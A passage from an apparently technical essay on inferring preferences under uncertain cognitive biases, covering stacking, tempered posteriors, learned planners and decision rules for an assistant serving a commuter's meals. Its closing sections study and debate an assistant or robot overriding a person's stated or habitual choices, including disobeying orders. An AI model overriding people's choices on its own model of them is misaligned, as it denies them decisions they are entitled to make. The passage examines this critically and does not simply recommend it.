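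Their simplest test draws data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and offers eight candidates with integer means from 1 to 8. Bayesian model averaging converges on the candidate with mean 3. Stacking mixes candidates, which predicts new data better except in very small samples. Adding copies of the candidate with mean 4 makes the Bayesian average worse, because each copy gets its own share of the prior. The stacked prediction doesn't change, although the weight is divided arbitrarily among the copies. This stability would help with a bias library that contains near-duplicates.

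In a regression test with 15 candidates, each using only one of the 15 relevant variables, stacking again predicted best. It was unstable in very small samples, and Yao and colleagues found that the leave-one-out estimates were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (Zulj, Jin and Magnusson, 2024) shows that stacking does at least as well as the best single candidate for some linear and logistic regressions, given enough data.

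A bias library written as a probabilistic program has a branch for each type. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) compares Bayesian model averaging with stacking on programs with branches. In one example, the Bayesian weight of a branch tended to jump to 0 or 1, while the stacked weights varied around a single central value. When one branch was clearly better, both methods chose it, and Bayesian averaging predicted slightly better.

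Language models can now write the candidate models. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 250 programs for each of three hazards (hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires) to predict the yearly losses of US counties. They fitted the usable programs to data from 20 counties and tested mixtures of these programs on 10 others. Their version of stacking also penalizes weights that differ from the Bayesian ones.

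| Task | Largest Bayesian weight | Largest stacking weights | Test score, Bayesian | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight among the programs but barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. For hurricanes and wildfires, the program with the most stacking weight wasn't the one that Bayesian averaging had chosen. The choice of program doesn't matter to someone who only wants to forecast losses, but it would matter a great deal if the programs were explanations of a person and disagreed about what the person wants. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the stacking weights capture the true uncertainty.

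### Why stacking weights are not beliefs about reward

For the commuter with the habit, the best stacked prediction is a donut probability of 0.80 every evening. Several mixtures produce it:

| Mixture | Predicted donut rate | Weight on preferring the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| 47% rational with v = 0.5, 53% biased with v = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 20% rational with v = 0.5, 80% biased with v = 1.5 | 0.80 | 80% |
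| 3% rational with v = 1.5, 97% biased with v = 1.5 | 0.80 | 100% |

All three get exactly the same score under the stacking objective, and so does any blend of them. The weight on preferring the dinner could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, and an optimization program would report whichever mixture it happened to reach.

Stacking also improves prediction by only 0.001 nats per evening over the leading hypothesis. It does not recover the 0.049 nats that the library loses by ignoring the habit, because a fixed mixture of candidates that treat evenings as independent still predicts the same donut rate every evening.

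*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) lets the weights depend on the situation and pulls the weights for situations with little data towards the average. If the weights could depend on the previous evening's choice, stacking would recover nearly all of the loss. After a donut, it would put all the weight on the biased hypothesis with v = 0.5, which predicts another donut with probability 0.86. After a dinner, it could put 56% of the weight on the rational hypothesis with v = 0.5 and 44% on the rational hypothesis with v = 1.5, which together predict a donut with probability 0.53. These predictions are excellent, but the weights would be absurd as beliefs, because they would mean that the commuter has a bias only after eating a donut and may start to prefer dinners after having one.

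Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, say that the weights only label the available ways of combining predictions. They even allow negative weights, which would make no sense as probabilities. For Yao, if the candidates' predictions are far enough apart, a candidate's weight is roughly the probability that it predicts a given observation best, but this is still a statement about prediction. So an observer can use stacking to forecast whether the commuter will buy a donut tonight, but shouldn't use its weights to average conclusions about what the commuter wants.

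### Slower updating

Another remedy keeps the Bayesian weights but makes them respond less to the data. The observer raises the likelihood to a power ζ between 0 and 1:

P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(choices | θ)^ζ

With ζ = 0.5, for example, two evenings count as much as one did before. Statisticians call this tempering.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive a power from an assumption about how wrong the model is. They imagine that the real data are a slightly corrupted version of data that would have followed the model. The observer therefore asks how probable it is that a hypothesis would produce data close to the real data, instead of exactly the real data. If closeness means a small KL divergence, and the observer's uncertainty about how close is close enough follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered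 posterior with

ζ = α / (α + n).

The n observations then count as nα/(α + n), which never exceeds α. In one example, someone wants to know whether a coin is fair, but flaws in the experiment make it land heads 51% of the time. The ordinary posterior eventually rejects fairness. With α = 1,250, which allows for an error of about two percentage points, the coarsened posterior still favors fairness. At 56% heads, the coarsened posterior also rejects fairness.

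For the commuter, α = 100 allows for an error of about six percentage points in the donut rate. The 600 evenings then count as 86, and the probability that the commuter prefers the dinner falls from 0.999 to 0.60. More evenings at the same donut rate would never raise that probability above 0.64.

The observer is no longer nearly certain of a false conclusion, but still favors it. Tempering raises every likelihood to the same power, so it doesn't change how the hypotheses rank by fit. It also makes the prior's influence permanent. With α = 100, an observer who started at 4 to 1 against the biased type would never conclude that the commuter probably prefers the dinner.

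Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of coarsening is that it leaves too much uncertainty when the model is better than expected. This matters mostly when each observation provides little evidence. The two leading hypotheses in the habit example differ by 0.012 nats per evening, so a cap of 100 evenings' worth of evidence limits their separation to 1.2 nats. The immediate offers of a boxed dinner provided 0.46 nats each, so the same cap would allow 46 nats, which is more than enough. Coarsening mainly discards distinctions so fine that a small error in the library could have produced them.

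The analyst still has to choose the power. Predictive accuracy is a poor guide because the power has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples, as McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) show in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) considers choosing the power by predictive checks with the log likelihood as the diagnostic, but that diagnostic would miss the commuter's habit.

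A fixed power only delays the problem. With ζ = 0.1, the observer needs 6,000 evenings instead of 600 to become just as sure of the same mistake. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, prove that, under standard conditions, the posterior for a model's parameters still concentrates around the best fit if the power shrinks more slowly than 1/n. They also compared several ways of tuning the power from the data, using a simulated regression that omits a relevant variable. Bayesian cross-validation gave powers that shrank at about the rate 1/n, while the powers from two other methods settled near a constant. So whether the observer's confidence keeps growing can depend on the tuning method.

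Averaging over resampled data also reduces overconfidence. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) proposes resampling the original dataset many times with replacement, computing the model probabilities for each new dataset, and averaging them. The averaged probabilities are more stable when all the models are wrong, and only slightly more cautious than necessary when one is right. For the commuter, resampling single evenings would lower the 0.999 to about 0.9. Resampling blocks of consecutive evenings, which preserves the runs of donuts, would lower it to about 0.8, but the wrong preference would still be the more probable one in both cases.

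### Catch-all types and combined biases

A wider library can reduce the misfit itself. The simplest addition is random error on a fraction of choices, like the lapses in the language-model experiments. Lapses would move each hypothesis's predicted donut rate closer to one half, which in this case helps the leading hypothesis, even though it is wrong. That hypothesis predicts slightly too many donuts, so lapses on 5.5% of evenings would let it match the 80% exactly. The rational hypothesis with v = 0.5 already predicts too few, so lapses would make its fit worse.

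A different kind of catch-all assumes some unknown probability of a donut without relating it to reward, so the commuter's preferences stay at their prior. If it treats evenings as independent, with every donut rate equally probable beforehand, the data favor the leading hypothesis over it by 13 to 1 after 600 evenings, so it gives no protection. If it allows one probability after a donut and another after a dinner, a typical record favors it over the leading hypothesis by more than a billion to one. Even with a prior of only one in a thousand on this catch-all, the observer then returns to a probability of one half that the commuter prefers the dinner, which is a much better answer than 0.999.

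But a catch-all represents only the patterns that someone thought to include, and a very flexible one can get most of the posterior probability even when it isn't needed. Miller and Dunson note that when every model is wrong, model averaging tends to favor more complex models as the data grow, even if a simple model describes the data well enough for practical purposes. They fit mixtures of bell-shaped groups to data from two skewed groups. As the sample grew, the mixture needed more and more small groups, which hid the two real ones. In a bias library, a flexible catch-all could similarly be favored because of a trivial quirk in the commuter's timing, and the observer would then learn nothing about the reward from otherwise informative behavior.

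It is better to model the pattern that the check found. Where possible, Yao and colleagues would replace separate candidates with a larger model that contains them all as special cases. If the observer gives both bias types a habit term of adjustable strength, the rational hypothesis with v = 0.5 can match the commuter exactly, but the biased one with v = 1.5 can't at any habit strength. With this one extra parameter, a typical record of 600 evenings favors the rational hypothesis by about 10,000 to 1, reversing the earlier conclusion.

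This success depends on the library including only two values of v. A biased commuter with k = 5, v = 3 and the same habit would behave exactly like the real one. Adding the habit term fixes the misfit, but different combinations of reward and bias can still predict exactly the same behavior.

### Learning the planner from data

The observer could try to learn the whole planner instead of adding biases one by one. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019. No amount of behavior can identify an unrestricted planner, so they first assumed that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This doesn't rule out a person who tries to minimize their own reward, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks.

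Their planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. Training can adjust the network to match a person's choices when the reward is known. It can also hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the network's choices match the person's.

The simulated people moved around random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of planner (optimal, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, myopic, overconfident and underconfident), each with and without Boltzmann noise. Every method had 8,000 policies to learn from. When the rewards behind 7,000 of them were known, the network learned the planner from those and then inferred the reward functions behind the other 1,000. When no rewards were known, it first learned to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal planners, then adjusted the planner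 and the rewards together.

The researchers scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function. They also tested how well each method predicted actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Reward, average over all simulated people | Reward, optimal person | Actions predicted, optimal person |
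|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| The same without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning calculation, assuming optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

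Among the networks, learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. The gain was especially large for noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning the planner from known rewards yielded over 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 75% to 77% when assuming Boltzmann noise. But for an optimal person, the exact calculation did about ten percentage points better than either learned planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

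Their detailed results are less one-sided than that verdict. The exact calculation beat the learned planners for all six people without noise, even when it assumed the wrong bias. With noise, it often did very badly, collecting only 8.7% of the maximum reward for a Boltzmann planner with no other bias. Calculating exactly therefore helped more than getting the bias right, but only when the assumptions about noise weren't also badly wrong.

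The network without the near-optimal start predicted actions most accurately but recovered almost none of the reward, while the exact calculation predicted them least accurately and recovered the most. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, which lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to the reward. Even so, choosing a method by its predictions would have meant choosing the one that recovered the least reward. The near-optimal start is a normative assumption, and the method fails without it.

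Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a particular bias, and much of the later work takes this approach. The models of limited memory and varying foresight described earlier keep an explicit planner and learn a few quantities inside it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* does the same for attention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite several studies in which learning how a person falls short of optimal improved the inferred reward.

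The assumption that people plan alike in similar environments is still strong. Shah and colleagues expected it to hold for variations of one task but not across different tasks, because people may use different rules of thumb in each. A planner learned from the commuter's choices at the station may therefore mispredict the same person's choices in a supermarket.

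## Choosing actions when the reward and the bias are both uncertain

Suppose an assistant program can have one meal ready for the commuter at the station exit each evening, either a donut or a boxed dinner. The commuter eats it immediately, so there is no delay to discount. The donut is worth 1. The dinner is worth 1.5 if this is the biased commuter (k = 2) and 0.5 if it is the rational one. If q is the probability that the dinner is worth 1.5, its expected reward is

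1.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5 + q,

so the dinner is the better choice on average when q is above 0.5.

If the commuter bought donuts on 73.1% of past evenings, the two hypotheses tie and q stays at its prior value. An assistant that starts with a probability of 0.6 for the biased hypothesis will serve dinner every evening, and one that starts with 0.4 will serve donuts to the same person with the same record. Both priors are reasonable. Each assistant estimates that its choice is better by only 0.1 an evening, but the commuter loses 0.5 an evening if that choice is wrong.

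The choice flips at 0.5 because a mistake is equally bad in either direction. If the biased commuter had k = 5, the same record would imply a dinner worth 3, and the choice would flip at q = 0.2. The decision therefore depends on both how strong the assistant thinks the bias is and how probable it is.

### Averaging rewards, averaging policies, or picking one explanation

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the posterior-weighted average reward function also has the smallest expected loss. This holds because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy leads to each situation. Its value under the average reward function therefore equals the average of its values under the individual reward functions, using the same posterior weights.

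The assistant plans to maximize the reward averaged over the joint posterior, without copying the person's biases. This average isn't enough if the plan depends on what the person does next. For example, an assistant that reserves a table at the café also has to predict whether the commuter will get past the donut shop, which depends on the commuter's type of bias.

Averaging policies means finding the best action under each hypothesis and choosing among these actions at random, in proportion to the hypotheses' probabilities. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) illustrates the difference with an assistant booking a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. One reward function subtracts 9 per hour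 and 1 per dollar, and the other subtracts 1 per hour and 9 per dollar.

If both reward functions are equally probable, their average subtracts 5 for each, and the best flight is the 5-hour one, with an average reward of −35. Averaging policies, or acting on whichever reward function seemed slightly more probable, would result in booking either the cheapest flight or the shortest, both of which have an average reward of −50.

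An assistant that acts on the single most probable explanation can also choose an action that is worse under hypotheses holding most of the posterior probability. If the commuter again chooses the donut on seven of ten evenings, but the prior probability of the biased type is 0.52 instead of 0.50, the most probable pair is the biased type with v = 1.5. This pair has a posterior probability of 0.40, and an assistant that acts on it serves dinner. But the two hypotheses with v = 0.5 have a combined probability of 0.59, and averaging over all the hypotheses favors the donut.

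*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) defends using the most probable reward function instead of the average. It describes five states in a row, with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. A person who always acts optimally keeps trying to move right. The best policy for the average reward returns to the left end from one of the states, contradicting what the person did, while the most probable reward function gives the right policy. The most probable reward function also lost less value than the average in the paper's grid experiments with the correct prior. With the right prior and an exact calculation, the average can't do worse in expectation, so the gap probably comes from sampling error, the assumed noise or the small number of runs. With a library of bias models, the goal is sometimes to find a policy that contradicts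 the person's behavior.

### A common unit for reward

Averaging rewards across types requires a unit of reward to mean the same thing for each type. Behavior can't guarantee this because it determines only the product of β and the rewards. Suppose a programmer fixes β at 2 for the rational type and at 1 for the biased type. The biased commuter's rewards double to 2 for the donut and 3 for the dinner, and the predicted choices stay the same. But the biased type now prefers the dinner by 1, while the rational type prefers the donut by only 0.5, so the assistant serves dinner whenever q is above 1/3.

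Several fields have looked for a neutral unit. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord study the problem for people unsure which moral theory is right. They consider rescaling each theory's values so that every theory has the same range, variance or other statistic. The table shows the results of several such methods for three options: going hungry (worth 0), the donut and the dinner.

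| What is equal under both types | Dinner is better when q is above |
|---|---|
| Value of a donut over going hungry | 0.50 |
| Range from worst to best option | 0.60 |
| Variance across options | 0.60 |
| Gap between the best option and the mean | 0.57 |
| Gap between the mean and the worst option | 0.63 |

For q between 0.50 and 0.57, the donut-based unit recommends dinner, while the statistical methods all recommend the donut. The statistical methods also depend on options that nobody intends to use. Without "going hungry" on the list, all four switch recommendations at q = 0.50, and would do so even if the dinner were worth 3 to the biased commuter.

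Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favor equal variance, on the principle that equally probable theories should have equal influence. Equalizing the gap between the mean and the maximum, or between the mean and the minimum, treats two theories differently when one is the other with its values reversed. Equalizing the range gives too much influence to theories that sort almost everything into two categories, such as permitted and forbidden.

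They also recommend computing the variance over all the decisions a person might face. Rescaling separately for each decision makes every decision equally important under every theory, and can rank A over B, B over C, and C over A. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among a language model's answers, does rescale separately for each prompt because the reward models that score the answers use different scales.

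Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, extend equal variance to sequences of decisions. Their program chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ over theories i of P(i) × [Qᵢ(s, a) − average of Qᵢ(s, ·)] / σᵢ,

where σᵢ² is the variance of theory i's values across actions, averaged over the situations the program encounters. They also tested a voting system that needs no common unit, in which each theory spends a budget of votes. One flaw is that it can't choose a compromise. Suppose a sandwich is worth 0.9 to the rational commuter and 1.4 to the biased one. At q = 0.5 it averages 1.15 and beats both the donut and the dinner, but it can't win the vote because it isn't the favorite under either hypothesis.

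*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that their search for a principled way to compare utilities across theories in a certain sense failed. Giving each hypothesis equal influence also seems less compelling for a bias library than for moral theories, because both hypotheses are about the same commuter. If one of them implies that more is at stake, the assistant has reason to give it more weight. It is probably better to assume that the value of a donut over going hungry is the same under both types, although the commuter's choices can't confirm this.

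### When to ask before acting

At q = 0.5, either meal is worth 1 on average. An assistant that knew whether the commuter was biased would serve the dinner to a biased commuter and the donut to a rational one, for an average of 1.25, so this knowledge is worth 0.25 per meal.

The assistant can get part of this by having the commuter choose once between the two foods, both available immediately. With β = 2, the commuter picks the preferred food with probability 0.731. If the assistant then serves whatever the commuter picked, the average rises to 0.731 × 1.25 + 0.269 × 0.75 ≈ 1.12. The choice is worth about 0.12, so the assistant should ask if doing so lowers the commuter's reward by less than that. Before prepaying for 20 identical meals, the same question would be worth about 2.3.

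The value falls as q moves away from one half, and it reaches zero at 0.27 and 0.73. At q = 0.2, a single choice still provides about 0.07 nats of information, but the donut remains the better bet even if the commuter picks the dinner. An assistant that chooses the most informative questions may therefore ask some whose answers can't change what it does.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) directs questions at possible mistakes in the assistant's policy, aiming for a policy that comes within ε of the best possible one with probability at least 1 − δ. For the commuter, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means asking until q is above 0.95 or below 0.05. If q starts at 0.5, one food has to get three choices ahead of the other, which takes about six choices on average. Once the assistant knows that the dinner is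 better than the donut, it doesn't need to find out whether the dinner is worth 1.5 or 3.

Asking matters most before a step that the assistant can't undo. Krasheninnikov and colleagues subtract a penalty from the value of each action. The penalty is proportional to how much the action reduces the reward still achievable, averaged over the possible reward functions. It applies to single actions instead of whole plans, so the assistant can start on a plan and stop to ask when the next step would rule out an option.

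### Cautious rules

Expected value treats a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 as equally good. Someone who worries about the assistant being wrong may want a more cautious rule:

- The worst-case rule picks the action whose lowest possible reward is highest.
- Minimax regret picks the action, or random mixture of actions, whose largest possible regret is smallest.
- Conditional value-at-risk, used earlier for a person's attitude to risk, here averages over the worst fraction α of the assistant's posterior.

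The dinner's conditional value-at-risk is 1.5 − (1 − q)/α if α is larger than 1 − q, and 0.5 otherwise. The assistant therefore serves dinner only if q is above 1 − α/2.

| Rule | Serves dinner | Average reward at q = 0.8 | Reward at q = 0.8 if the dinner is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | if q > 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Value-at-risk, worst half | if q > 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Value-at-risk, worst tenth | if q > 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
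| Minimax regret | on half of all evenings | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | never, unless q = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Minimax regret and the worst-case rule ignore q unless it is exactly 0 or 1, so they discard almost everything the assistant has learned. Conditional value-at-risk uses q but requires someone to choose α. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) maximizes a weighted average of expected value and conditional value-at-risk. With equal weights and α = 0.1, the assistant would serve dinner if q were above 0.91.

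The method was tested on a factory that has to decide when to replace parts in aging machines, with uncertain costs. The expected-value policy never replaced parts. The most cautious policy always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate weights on caution greatly improved the worst outcomes while making the average outcome only slightly worse.

Cautious rules can also depend on an arbitrary choice of zero, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design*. So far we have fixed the donut's value at 1. Suppose we instead fix the dinner's value at 1 and let the donut be worth 0.5 or 1.5. The differences in value between the foods are the same as before, but the worst-case rule now always picks the dinner. Expected value and minimax regret still make the same choices as before, because they depend only on these differences.

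One remedy is to measure every action against a baseline, such as what the person already does. For the commuter, any departure from 73.1% donuts could be worse under one of the hypotheses, so the safest policy by this measure is to serve donuts on 73.1% of evenings, which reproduces the commuter's behavior, including any bias in it.

In experiments from 2026, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies optimized for the average reward with cautious policies optimized for the worst tenth of the posterior on 100 random grids. They scored a random policy as 0 and the best policy for the true reward as 100. With an accurate but slow sampler, the cautious policies raised the score in the worst tenth from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the posterior average from 112.1 to 107.7. With a faster variational method, they lowered the average from 106.4 to 89.6, while the score in the worst tenth hardly changed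 (49.0 to 49.7).

Bajgar and colleagues suggest that the faster method captures the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. A bias library may have a similar weakness, since the tails depend heavily on which unusual types it includes. Caution about the reward also makes an assistant avoid unfamiliar things that would have been good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it would be better to use the posterior to ask follow-up questions.

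### Overriding a real preference

An assistant that serves dinner to someone who mostly buys donuts may be overriding a real preference. If the person is the rational commuter, each dinner leaves them 0.5 worse off, and they may reasonably resent an assistant that treats their taste as a flaw.

The usual reply is that acting on raw choices also assumes a model of the person. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers what a person wants from that person's orders. They prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. Serving donuts because the commuter buys them likewise amounts to assuming that q is below 0.5.

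I find this reply correct but incomplete. It shows that deferring to choices isn't neutral, but gives no reason to trust the library's model instead. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe, but also that machines are sometimes wrong, and people shouldn't accept their refusals when they are.

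People may also value making their own decisions, and the assistant can include this in the reward. Suppose the commuter loses c whenever the assistant decides for them. Serving dinner is then worth 0.5 + q − c, while offering both foods immediately is worth 0.87 + 0.5q. With c = 0, the assistant should serve dinner only if q is above 0.73, and the gain then comes entirely from preventing random mistakes. If c is more than about 0.13, offering the choice is better at every q. The assistant can therefore often help a biased person by removing the delay that triggers the bias and letting them choose.

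### Early work on assistants with wrong models

Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models. The simulated people were noisily rational, and each order was a choice among ten actions whose value depended on ten features. A robot with the right model eventually did better than one that always obeyed. With noisier people, this advantage was larger but took longer to appear.

If the robot's model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still learned what the person wanted. Assuming the wrong amount of noise made no difference to a robot that acted on the maximum-likelihood reward function, but it could change the actions of one that used the posterior average. Milli and colleagues concluded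 that assistants should err on the side of obedience until their models improve.

They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had it received no other orders. With the highest-likelihood method, it would refuse only an order that no reward function in its model could justify. If it would often have refused, this suggests that the model is missing something and the robot should keep obeying. The test would not reveal a missing bias type in the commuter's library, because some reward function in the library justifies each donut or dinner that the commuter with a habit buys.
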